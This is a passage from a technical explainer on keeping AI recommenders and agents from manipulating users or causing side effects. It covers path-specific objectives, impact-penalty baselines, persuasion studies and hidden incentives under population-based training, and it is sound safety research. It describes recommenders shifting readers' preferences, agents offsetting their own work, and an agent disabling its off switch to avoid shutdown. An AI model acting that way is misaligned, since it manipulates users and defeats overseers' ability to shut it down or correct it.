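The replacement stage uses the path-specific score, which measures how well each network would have done if users' interests had followed the baseline. For the policy baseline, the researchers simulated how interests would have developed under random recommendations. For the state baseline, they assumed that each user's preference for their favourite type grows slightly at every step. For the fixed state, they kept interests as they were at the start.

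The simulation ran for 2,000 steps with 100 different random seeds. All three versions reduced the drift in interests and added less than 15% to the training time. An earlier remedy, moving the recommenders between groups of users, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it.

No version stopped the drift, since even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some. The path-specific objective removes the part of the drift that comes from favouring networks that benefit from influencing readers' interests, and leaves the part that comes from recommending articles well. The second part is built into the simulation's rule for how interests change, so the result isn't evidence of how real readers' tastes behave.

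### Influence with a direction but no incentive

The random recommender's influence is haphazard. Side effects are more dangerous when they consistently push in the same direction, which can happen without any control incentive. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) illustrates this with a mobile game. The game matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, concludes that the weapon made the difference, and buys one. To stop the manipulation, the designers have the matching system predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

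In the first version, the opponent carries either a plain longsword or a flashy, more expensive sword that is no better. Both swords handle alike, so the player learns the same skills from either match. The cut works here because, with the ranking held fixed, the system predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword in both cases, and it has no reason to prefer the opponent with the flashy sword.

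In the second version, the costly weapon is a mace. A player who loses to a mace starts learning to fight with one, so the match changes the player's skills as well as the ranking. To score the match, the system must predict what a player with mace skills and the original ranking would buy, but its data include no such player. Suppose the longsword costs 5 and the mace 20. A model in which players buy according to their ranking predicts that they will spend 5 after either match, while a model in which they buy according to their skills predicts 20 after the match with the mace. Both models fit the data equally well. A system that learned the second model behaves just as it did before the cut.

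The problem is that the skills serve as a proxy for the ranking. The two have nonzero mutual information, meaning that knowing one tells you about the other. A wrong estimate of the baseline cannot by itself reward the system for changing players' taste, but a wrong model of what drives the reward can credit the effects of that change to a path the designers did not cut. More data may not fix this, because players who learn the mace without coming to overrate it are rare and odd. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks. The system might then generalize from this artist to every player.

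The reply to criticism of the method agreed that side effects remain possible, and the word "instrumental" was added to "control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong thought the danger was greater than the reply suggested, because the system can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the player.

Another commenter suggested treating skills as delicate too. This works, but other variables may also carry information about the ranking, and each one the designers protect leaves the system less able to increase purchases. The commenter noted that choosing opponents at random would be a simpler way to achieve the same result.

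The system's influence can also have a direction when its model is perfectly accurate. Farquhar and colleagues give the case of a user for whom the most interesting content would also be radicalising. A recommender whose only objective is to interest this user will therefore radicalise them. Carroll and colleagues classify the path-specific approach among objectives that judge outcomes by the preferences a person would have had without the system. They also describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. Judged by his current preferences, the best thing an assistant can do is push him into poetry, which changes those preferences and leaves him miserable.

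The other case is clickbait, where the cut removes a restraint. Suppose clickbait earns 6 and honest news earns 5, but a reader who has seen clickbait loses trust and brings in only 2 at each later step. Over three steps, clickbait earns 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 and news earns 15, so an ordinary recommender shows news. If trust is part of the delicate state, the cut leaves the lost trust out of the calculation, and the recommender shows clickbait because it scores 18 to news's 15. The ordinary recommender shows news only because it counts the revenue lost when the reader loses trust.

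### How small changes add up

Whether side effects matter depends on how often they happen, whether they last and whether they push in the same direction. Suppose each step carries a 1% chance of a lasting change in the delicate state. The chance of getting through 100 steps without one is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. Over 300 steps, it is about 95%. Cutting the risk per step to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 steps to about 10%, but over 1,000 steps it is again about 63%.

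That calculation assumes the state never recovers. If an altered state has a 10% chance of recovering at each step, the state is altered for only 1 step in 11 in the long run. If the chance is 1%, it is altered half the time. A system can therefore tolerate frequent accidents when the world corrects them quickly. An agent that exploits altered states can make things worse just by slowing the recovery.

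Direction matters even more over long periods. Suppose each article moves a reader's taste one notch towards narrow or broad. If the two are equally likely, the moves mostly cancel, and after 10,000 articles the taste will typically have moved about 100 notches one way or the other. If the most appealing article is a narrowing one 60% of the time, the taste will move about 2,000 notches towards narrow. A test with 25 articles could easily miss this, because the expected drift would be 5 notches, about the same size as the random variation.

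A single counterexample can refute a claim that a state is stable, but no number of successes can prove it. Farquhar and colleagues note that a manipulable state can't be stable under every possible behaviour, since some behaviour would harm it and an agent might behave that way by chance. We can therefore claim only that harm is unlikely under the behaviour a particular system will actually show. Besides political beliefs, they find stability most plausible for things that designers can isolate, such as the machinery that computes a reward.

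Even this modest claim takes a lot of evidence. If designers observe 300 independent steps without a lasting change, they can rule out a risk of 1% per step with 95% confidence, but a slightly smaller risk would still make a change more likely than not over 100 steps. To show with the same confidence that the risk over 100 steps is below 5%, they would need nearly 6,000 such steps. They would also need the deployed system to behave like the one they tested. Many lasting changes are also too gradual to detect in any one step.

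### Measurements on people

The best evidence so far suggests that influence on political opinion accumulates slowly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

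The open conversation showed that chatbots can persuade, so weak chatbots don't explain why the covert effect was small. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, likewise found across nearly 19,000 conversations that AI systems persuaded people more than professional canvassers and championship debaters. They attribute the advantage to how much information the systems supply and how fast. A covert chatbot probably supplies far less information, because it has to wait for its topic to come up and then slip an argument into a conversation about something else. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that the persuasive power measured in studies has carried over outside those studies.

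These results fit the hypothesis that political opinions are manipulable but fairly stable, the combination that path-specific objectives need. They are somewhat stronger evidence of stability than a test of unintended side effects would be, because the covert chatbot was deliberately trying to change people's minds. Even if none of the effect faded, covert persuasion at this rate would take a year and a half to three years, depending on the measure, to match one open conversation. But the experiment covered only one policy and pushed people against their existing views. A recommender's side effects usually push people further in the direction they already lean, which may be easier.

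Eight weeks is also short compared with the years people spend with a recommender, and how much influence builds up over those years depends on how much of each effect lasts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained a month later. Suppose a person has one such conversation every month, each has the same initial effect, and 40% of that effect remains after a month. If the effect keeps shrinking to 40% of its size each month, the total never exceeds 1.7 times the effect of one conversation. If the remaining 40% is permanent, the total after twelve conversations is 5.4 times that effect and still growing. One follow-up after a month can't distinguish these cases.

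Other attitudes seem less stable. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then talked for five minutes with one or the other, chosen at random. The AI was instructed only to be supportive and empathetic. People who talked to the AI became more willing to choose one again, whether or not they had wanted to at first. In a further study, run with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day over 28 days. Their preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

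Nobody told the AI in those two experiments to make people prefer it, so the shift is a plausible case of a side effect with a direction. The shift can also reinforce itself, because a person who has come to prefer the AI will have more personal conversations with it. Shi and colleagues call these choices path-dependent for this reason. The chance of a further change at each step then rises as changes accumulate, which makes the arithmetic above too optimistic. An assistant with a perfect path-specific objective would gain nothing by encouraging the preference, but would still produce it by being pleasant to talk to.

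### Limiting the change itself

The problem in these cases is the change itself, not a reward for causing it, so the natural fix is to restrict change directly. Carroll and colleagues examine a rule that lets a system maximise a person's satisfaction only if the person's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system. This rules out side effects as well as deliberate influence, but in most of their examples the only policy that satisfies the rule is to do nothing.

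They also propose a looser rule that permits some influence. The system may adopt a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction under every preference they could come to have. Under this rule, an assistant leaves Derek out of poetry and a recommender shows news instead of clickbait, so the rule handles both cases where judging by a person's unaffected preferences fails. It still allows only inaction when a person's possible preferences conflict sharply enough, as Bob's do.

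That caution is welcome in Bob's case, but Carroll and colleagues describe another case with exactly the same numbers. Diana is lying tired on the couch, scrolling through bad news, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once energised she would want it, even for the times when she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. No rule based only on the rewards and how they change can do both, so the designers have to judge which changes are good, which the path-specific objective was meant to spare them.

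## How the baseline moves during a long episode

Any limit on how much a recommender changes a reader's taste needs a baseline, because taste also changes without the recommender. A path-specific objective scores each action as if the state were at its baseline, whereas an impact penalty scores the real state and subtracts points for its distance from the baseline. With a penalty, a path again runs from the decision through the reader's taste to the reward, so the agent has a control incentive to keep taste near the baseline. Whether that is harmless depends on where the baseline lies, and the candidate baselines move far apart over a long episode, meaning one run of the agent from start to finish.

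### Four reference points

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form for such penalties. If xₜ is the whole state of the world at step t, robust and delicate parts together, the agent's score at that step is

R(xₜ) − λ · d(xₜ, bₜ)

Here R is the reward the designers wrote, bₜ is the baseline, d measures distance, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Let N(x) be the state that follows x if the agent does nothing for one step, and Nᵗ(x) the state after t such steps. The usual baselines are then:

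- **Starting state:** bₜ = x₀, the world as it was when the episode began.
- **Inaction:** bₜ = Nᵗ(x₀), the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted.
- **Stepwise inaction:** bₜ = N(xₜ₋₁), the world as it would now be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.
- **Trusted policy:** bₜ = Pᵗ(x₀) or P(xₜ₋₁), where P is one step under a default policy that designers trust.

The stepwise version comes from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), which points out that each baseline rests on an assumption about how the world came to suit people. For the starting state, the assumption is that the world was already well arranged when the agent arrived. For the inaction baseline, it is that processes then under way would arrange it well. For stepwise inaction, it is that people and natural processes keep rearranging the world in response to the agent.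 Stepwise inaction is the most permissive of the three because the baseline is reset at each step to whatever the world has become.

### Fifty steps of drift

Suppose a reader's taste starts at 0 and the recommender moves it 1 unit towards narrow at every step. Of that unit, 0.2 is natural drift that would have happened anyway. A trusted policy, perhaps a human editor's selection, would have moved it 0.3. After 50 steps the taste stands at 50, and the baselines give very different accounts of the recommender's influence:

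| Baseline | Assumed taste at step 50 | Gap from the real taste |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | 50 |
| Inaction since the start | 10 | 40 |
| Trusted policy since the start | 15 | 35 |
| Inaction for the last step | 49.2 | 0.8 |
| Trusted policy for the last step | 49.3 | 0.7 |

If designers tolerate a gap of up to 1 unit, the inaction baseline triggers an alarm at the second step, when the gap reaches 1.6. The starting-state baseline also triggers an alarm at the second step, but it would trigger one at the sixth step even if the recommender did nothing, because natural drift would by then have moved the taste 1.2 units. With the stepwise baseline, the gap is 0.8 at every step, so the recommender never exceeds the tolerance, even in an episode of 5,000 steps.

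With the stepwise baseline, however, a penalty proportional to the gap still captures the influence. It adds up to 40 over the episode, which is exactly the recommender's own contribution. A threshold fails, as does any measure that gives small changes disproportionately little weight. If the penalty is the square of the gap, for example, 50 small pushes add up to a penalty of 32, while a single push of 40 gets a penalty of 1,600. The inaction baseline overstates the influence when the penalty applies at every step, because it counts the same early pushes repeatedly. Its proportional penalty comes to 1,020. Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline partly to stop this repeated counting.

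Recent work, such as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), still compares each action with a default action at the same step. That paper's method also adjusts λ while the system runs, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The guarantee covers slow drift only if someone has counted it as an undesirable outcome.

Path-specific objectives face a similar choice between restarting the baseline at each decision and running it from the start. In the formal version of Farquhar and colleagues, the policy baseline for n steps ahead is the delicate part of Pⁿ(xₜ), so it restarts from the present state at each decision. When the recommender makes its fiftieth choice, it plans for a reader whose taste is already 49, and the baseline includes the 39.2 units that its own earlier choices caused. If the designers instead run the baseline from the start,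 the recommender picks articles for a reader at 15 while the real reader is at 49. Farquhar and colleagues say this kind of divergence is why the older remedy of moving recommenders between groups of users works poorly over many steps.

### Blame for natural change

The starting-state baseline counts every change after the agent is switched on against the agent, including the movement of a clock's hands, so the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing things. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a small grid world modelled on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt carries a dish towards a hungry diner, who eats it if it arrives. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square and can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt.

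Their main distance measure, relative reachability, counts lost options. Let V(x, y) be the ease of getting from state x to state y, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the trip takes longer. If x is the current state and b is the baseline state, the penalty is the average, over all states y, of the amount by which V(x, y) falls short of V(b, y), with any surplus counted as zero. A second measure, attainable utility, uses the rewards an agent could obtain under a range of other goals. With either measure and the starting-state baseline, the agent took the diner's sushi off the belt, because eating the sushi removes options that existed at the start. With the inaction and stepwise baselines, it left the sushi alone.

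A cruder measure, the difficulty of returning to the baseline state itself, did not cause this interference even when the starting state was the baseline. The agent could not make the starting state reachable again, so it received the maximum penalty either way and had no reason to interfere with the sushi.

In the 50-step case, the starting-state penalty would reward a recommender for pushing the reader's taste back by 0.2 at every step. The reader's taste would stay as it was on the first day for as long as the recommender ran.

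### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

The stepwise baseline has trouble with actions whose harm comes later. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and two steps later the vase falls off the end and breaks. Immediately after the action, the vase is intact in both the real state and the baseline. By the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the baseline contains a broken vase too, and the full harm doesn't show up in the comparison at any step.

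The standard repair is an inaction rollout. The designers simulate doing nothing from both the real state and the baseline state, then compare the two futures. The vase breaks only in the future that starts from the real state, so the agent is penalized when it puts the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues compare the futures at a single later step, which misses anything that happens after that step. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step, weighting the comparison k steps ahead by (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1.

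One of Turner and colleagues' examples shows how much a rollout matters. In it, an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. The penalty uses an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. Without a rollout, the penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is only 1, because an agent that waited one step could still disable it at the second. With a rollout, the penalty compares disabling the switch with actually being shut down, so it is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their default discount factor. In their tests, the version of the agent with no model for simulating rollouts disabled the switch.

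Rollouts simulate only what follows the latest action, so they don't solve the 50-step problem. If the reader keeps whatever taste the recommender has produced, the two simulated futures stay 0.8 apart no matter how many steps are simulated.

### Offsetting

The inaction baseline avoids the problem of the new normal because the agent's actions can't change it. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* makes this point when discussing agents that evade penalties by building other agents. But a baseline that never incorporates the agent's effects gives the agent a reason to undo its own work.

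Krakovna and colleagues show this with another vase, which starts on the belt and will break unless the agent removes it. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so every later step with an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent's best plan is to take the vase off, collect the reward, and put it back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting. In the experiments, agents with the inaction baseline did this whenever the distance measure penalized removing the vase, except for one variant that sometimes avoided it. Measures that penalize only irreversible changes gave no penalty for removing the vase, so the agent had nothing to offset. No agent with the stepwise baseline put the vase back, because that baseline penalizes each change only once.

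A recommender with an inaction baseline would have a similar reason to move the reader's taste back by 40 units. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) warns that reversing old changes can do severe harm, since other people may have made decisions that depend on those changes. For example, a reader who has spent a year on one subject may have changed jobs because of it.

### Why no baseline passes every test

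People sometimes want an agent to offset the effects of its actions. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With a stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase becomes the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. An inaction baseline compares the outcome with one where the agent never opened the door and the vase stayed intact, so the agent closes the door.

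Together, the three cases leave no winner:

| What the agent should do | Starting state | Inaction since the start | Stepwise with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the diner's sushi alone | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Leave the rescued vase off the belt | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Close the door on the way out | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

Saving the vase on the belt is the purpose of the task, whereas opening the door is only a means. An agent should undo the side effects of the means and preserve the purpose, but a baseline doesn't distinguish between them. The stepwise baseline discourages the agent from undoing either, and the inaction baseline encourages it to undo both.

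The door problem can also arise with a recommender. Suppose the reader will cancel her other newspapers if her taste reaches 30, and the rollouts last 12 steps. At step 28 her taste reaches 28, and natural drift would carry it to 30.4 by the end of the rollout. Without the latest push it would have reached only 29.6, so the recommender is penalized for the cancellation. From step 29 onwards she cancels with or without the latest push, so further pushes add no penalty for the cancellation. Steering her taste back to 27 would still prevent the cancellation, but a measure that counts change in either direction would penalize the recommender for doing so. Without the recommender, her taste would have taken 150 steps to reach 30.

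In a later revision of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of Turner and colleagues' stepwise baseline, but in 2020 they recommended the inaction baseline instead. As a compromise, they let the penalty encourage all offsetting and use the task reward to protect the purpose of the task. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step in which the vase is intact, rather than 50 when it rescues the vase, it loses future reward by putting the vase back on the belt.

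Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harmful side effects of the finished state. Many tasks have no finished state, and the agent earns reward bit by bit. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off.

Another compromise restarts the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a task reward. The rescued vase then becomes part of the baseline, but the open door does not, because the agent earns the shopping reward only at the shop. Designers still need rollouts at each restart to catch delayed harm. Restarting on reward works when rewards are rare, but a recommender that earns a point for every click would restart its baseline almost constantly, so it would become a stepwise baseline.

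*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* reports a similar dilemma for preferences. Each of the eight natural objectives it compares may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

### When doing nothing is a bad default

All these comparisons assume that doing nothing is harmless. For an agent driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that such an agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee also spills in the baseline. Lindner and colleagues point out that starting the baseline at the beginning of the episode may not help, since the agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving. A trusted policy, such as following the road, is the natural replacement for doing nothing, but someone with expert knowledge has to design it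 for each task.

Whichever default designers choose, a baseline that runs from the start becomes harder to simulate as the episode lengthens. In a chaotic world, tiny differences grow until the simulated world and the real one barely resemble each other. Lindner and colleagues argue that nearly every action then carries a heavy penalty. If the penalty weight λ is large, the agent does nothing, and if it is small, the agent can cause real harm as well as irrelevant changes in the weather. Better prediction makes this worse, because an agent with an excellent physics model foresees more of the differences. Describing the world more coarsely helps only partly, since chaos also affects coarse features such as whether it rains.

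Random variation makes the baseline uncertain even without chaos. Suppose the reader's natural drift averages 0.2 units per step but varies randomly from step to step with a standard deviation of 1. Two independent runs of the same reader without a recommender would typically end up about 10 units apart after 50 steps. The recommender's 40-unit effect over those steps would still stand out, but its 0.8-unit effect in a single step would be hard to distinguish from random differences of about 1.4 units. A long comparison is therefore better at detecting a steady push, provided that the designers know the average drift.

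In an appendix to the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues ask for a stricter baseline, in which every chance event turns out as it did in reality. If a visitor would knock over a vase in one case out of ten, the agent should leave the visitor alone in that case and avoid breaking the vase in the other nine. A simulator can reproduce the chance events by reusing its random numbers, but they see no clear way to do this outside a simulator.

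For real readers, designers would have to infer those chance events from records, and *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) shows how this inference breaks down over time. A record of one person's behaviour helps to predict what that person would have done under other actions. As the imagined path moves away from the recorded one, the record may stop being informative, and the prediction becomes the same as it would be for people in general. In the 50-step case, the reader's recent clicks show how she behaves with a taste near 50, but the inaction baseline depends on how she would behave near 10. The paper constructs models that include only paths on which the record remains informative. This restricts which policies can be recommended, though the paper's experiments still found policies close to the best.

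### Penalising shifts away from a trusted policy

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) is the most developed use of these ideas for recommenders. Its two baselines are the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that chose at random. Carroll and colleagues call the changes under the random recommender "natural preference shifts". Ideally, these would be the changes in someone who could see all available content and choose freely among it, and random recommendations are a practical substitute.

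Their distance measure captures how much the user's enjoyment of the chosen items depends on the change in her preferences. It is the value of those items to her now minus their value to a user with the baseline preferences. Adding both penalties to the ordinary objective and rearranging gives a sum of three terms: engagement judged by current, initial and natural preferences. The researchers weighted the three equally. Since current preferences still count, the recommender can still gain by changing them, which it could not do under a path-specific objective. The other two terms only ensure that many such changes bring no net gain.

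They tested the method on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. The users start near 130° and behave more predictably near 80° and, especially, near 270°. Predictable users bring more engagement. With random recommendations, preferences drift towards 80°, whereas a recommender trained for long-term engagement drives them towards 270°. The totals below use the simulation's true preferences:

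| Recommender | Judged by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, with penalties | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender gets the most engagement, but people with their original preferences would get nothing from what it shows. The penalties reduce its engagement by about 30% and largely remove the problem. The simulation rewards manipulation by design, so the size of the gain may not carry over to real platforms.

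Nobody can observe preferences directly on a real platform, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on records of what simulated users saw and chose, and used it to predict how preferences would change under a new recommender. This method relies on an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices, though moderate errors in that rule did little damage. Under the learned model, the unpenalised long-term recommender scored 8.91 instead of its true 6.33, and the penalised one scored 14.87 instead of 16.05. When the researchers also trained the recommenders on simulated users from the learned model, the unpenalised one scored 7.17 instead of 3.36. The ranking was right each time, but the scores were too high for the recommenders that changed people most. This error is especially serious because a company might use the score to decide whether a system is safe enough to release.

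### How model errors grow

To predict many steps ahead, the learned model generates a choice, adds it to the user's history as if it had happened, and predicts again. Each error becomes part of the input to the next prediction. The histories also look less and less like the training data, which in this study consisted of 7,500 records of only 10 steps each.

How fast the errors grow depends on how taste changes. If designers assume that taste drifts naturally by 0.3 a step when it actually drifts by 0.2, the inaction baseline is wrong by 1 unit after 10 steps and by 5 after 50. If taste grows in proportion to its current level, the error compounds. For example, if taste grows by 5% a step and the model assumes 6%, the prediction is 10% too high after 10 steps and 61% too high after 50. If taste instead moves a tenth of the way back to a resting point at each step, a constant error of 0.1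 a step never adds up to more than 1 unit. A test over 10 steps may not show which of these cases applies.

Starting the prediction from today's user keeps it short but brings back the problem of the new normal. Carroll and colleagues recognise that earlier recommenders have already shifted existing users' preferences, perhaps to extremes, so forward predictions will miss some of the harm. They propose working backwards, using one network to estimate a user's initial preferences from later behaviour and another to predict how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. This recovers an older, unrecorded baseline, but with some loss of accuracy because it reconstructs only the user's preferences and not the rest of her state of mind.

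### Restarting less often, or keeping two baselines

Naiff and Goel consider a baseline that restarts every τ steps a reasonable middle ground between one that restarts at every step and one that never restarts. Within each window of τ steps, the agent has a reason to undo temporary changes, as when a robot closes the door it opened to fetch groceries. It has no reason to reverse changes from long ago, which people may have come to rely on. But it may also undo useful work within the window, and it will not be penalized for harm that appears after the window ends.

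In the taste example, a recommender that uses its full tolerance of 1 unit can move the reader by 1 unit beyond natural drift in every window. If the designers overestimate natural drift by 0.1 a step, longer windows reduce this influence but make the baseline less accurate:

| Baseline restarts | Influence allowed over 50 steps | Error in the baseline by the end of a window |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 50 | 0.1 |
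| Every 5 steps | 10 | 0.5 |
| Every 10 steps | 5 | 1 |
| Never | 1 | 5 |

With a 10-step window, the error alone can use up the whole tolerance, so a recommender that did nothing would appear to be at its limit. Restarting the baseline every 10 steps also allows 50 units of drift over 500 steps, and a longer window only slows that drift.

A penalty can combine two baselines, as in Carroll and colleagues' method, to define a range of acceptable outcomes. Suppose a reader's initial taste is 0 and her natural taste after 50 steps would be 10. If the penalty for each baseline is proportional to the distance from it, and both are weighted equally, the total penalty is the same for every taste between 0 and 10 and rises only outside that range. The recommender then no longer has a reason to hold the reader at 0 or to push her to exactly 10. But it could also suppress all her natural drift without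 increasing the penalty.

Alternatively, designers can score actions with a baseline that restarts at every step and use the inaction baseline only as an alarm. The recommender then serves the reader as she is now, and an alarm set at 10 units would sound at step 13, when the recommender's own contribution reaches 10.4. Because the inaction baseline doesn't affect the score, it creates no incentive to push the reader back. This holds only if alarms don't reduce the recommender's reward in training. If an alarm ends the episode and the lost reward counts, the recommender again gains by controlling the reader's taste, now to keep it just inside the limit. The designers also have to maintain a long-range model of the reader, whose errors grow over time, and decide what to do for someone who has already moved 10 units and may prefer to stay there.

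## How training can restore an incentive the objective removed

An alarm that ends an episode early changes what a recommender can gain from a reader's taste, even though each article keeps the same score. An agent's incentives therefore depend on how training uses its results as well as on how designers score each action. Training often has two levels. At the inner level, an algorithm adjusts one agent after each action, perhaps using only that action's reward. At the outer level, an automatic search compares whole agents and keeps the best. If the search ranks agents by what they actually earned, it can restore an incentive that the inner level leaves out, as happened with the company that kept its top-earning recommender.

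*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) was the first paper to show this in experiments. It defines an auto-induced distributional shift as any change that a learning system causes in its own future inputs. A recommender causes one when it changes its readers' interests or drives some readers away. Such shifts can be welcome, as when a system that warns drivers of collisions makes collisions rarer.

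An incentive to cause a shift is present if the shift would improve the system's performance. It is hidden if no amount of training would lead the system to cause the shift more often than chance. An algorithm that counts only immediate reward is meant to hide such incentives, because the later reward still exists but shouldn't influence learning. But a routine change to the algorithm can reveal the incentive even when the reward stays the same.

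### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

One of their tests adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the agent plays each round against its own previous action, which gives four possible rewards:

| Previous action | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

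Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −1/2. The designers want the agent to maximise only its present reward, so it should defect, and cooperating is a failure in this test. Cooperating corresponds to a recommender giving up a few clicks today to narrow a reader's taste and get more clicks tomorrow.

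The agent doesn't observe its previous action, and a single number determines how likely it is to defect. The inner level adjusts this number with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes well-rewarded actions more likely. For each action, the inner level counts only the reward from the same round. Agents trained this way almost always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth of the agents with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as how fast each agent learns. The copies keep everything the originals learned, so the method selects behaviour directly. In this test, it ranked agents by their reward in the last round of each interval.

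With this outer level in place, agents in large populations often learned to cooperate, although the rewards and the inner algorithm had not changed. Cooperation was more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, and with shorter intervals, which give the method more chances to copy such an agent.

The same thing happened in a prediction task. A system repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each averaging 0, so its best guess for both is 0. If it guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other has no random variation at the next step, so it is trivial to predict. The high guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error later. Ordinary training produced guesses near 0, but adding population-based training often produced high ones.

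A causal influence diagram of the outer level explains these results. At this level, the decision is which agent to copy. An agent's parameters affect every action it takes during the interval, each action affects the next reward, and the last reward determines the ranking. A directed path therefore runs from the choice of parameters, through the agent's earlier actions, to the quantity that selection maximises. This path remains even when the inner level ignores later rewards.

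### A longer time scale and a correlation

The outer level responds to longer-term consequences than the inner level does. In the last round of a ten-round interval, an agent that cooperated throughout earns 0 and one that defected throughout earns −1/2, so selection copies the cooperator.

But agents also learned to cooperate when the interval was a single round, even though each ranking then used only one reward, a horizon no longer than the inner level's. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between an agent's present policy and its present state. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to start from the better state.

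They illustrate this with five agents that do no learning of their own. All five cooperate until agent 1 switches to defection. After each round, the best agent's policy replaces the worst agent's. Continuing their example by these rules gives the following rewards (D for defects, C for cooperates):

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | Change of policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, 1/2 | C, 0 | C, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a defector |
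| 2 | D, −1/2 | D, 1/2 | C, 0 | None |
| 3 | D, −1/2 | D, −1/2 | C, 0 | Agent 1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | C, −1 | D, −1/2 | C, 0 | None |
| 5 | C, 0 | D, −1/2 | C, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a cooperator |
| 6 | C, 0 | C, −1 | C, 0 | None |
| 7 | C, 0 | C, 0 | C, 0 | None |

A new defector benefits for one round from the cooperation that came before it. After that, it suffers the effects of its own defection, and selection removes it.

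Two control experiments distinguished between the explanations. In one, a second copy of REINFORCE replaced population-based training at the outer level and maximised the total reward over each interval. Agents then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one round, as the time-scale explanation predicts.

The other control had no outer level and used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. The agent gave no weight to future reward and acted at random one time in ten. If its previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would defect. But an agent that keeps repeating its previous action mostly earns −1/2 for defecting after defecting and 0 for cooperating after cooperating. Repeated defection therefore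 lowers the estimate for defection until the agent switches. In 3 of 5 runs, the two estimates stayed close together and the agent cooperated 80 to 90% of the time.

In a larger set, 10 of 30 runs failed this way, and longer runs of 50,000 rounds showed the same behaviour. However, the researchers had to arrange the starting conditions by giving the agent one invented memory of defecting after a defection and setting its previous action to cooperation. Without that start, Q-learning always learned to defect. The experiment shows that giving no weight to the future doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it provides little evidence of how often the failure would arise by itself.

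### Selecting recommenders by accuracy

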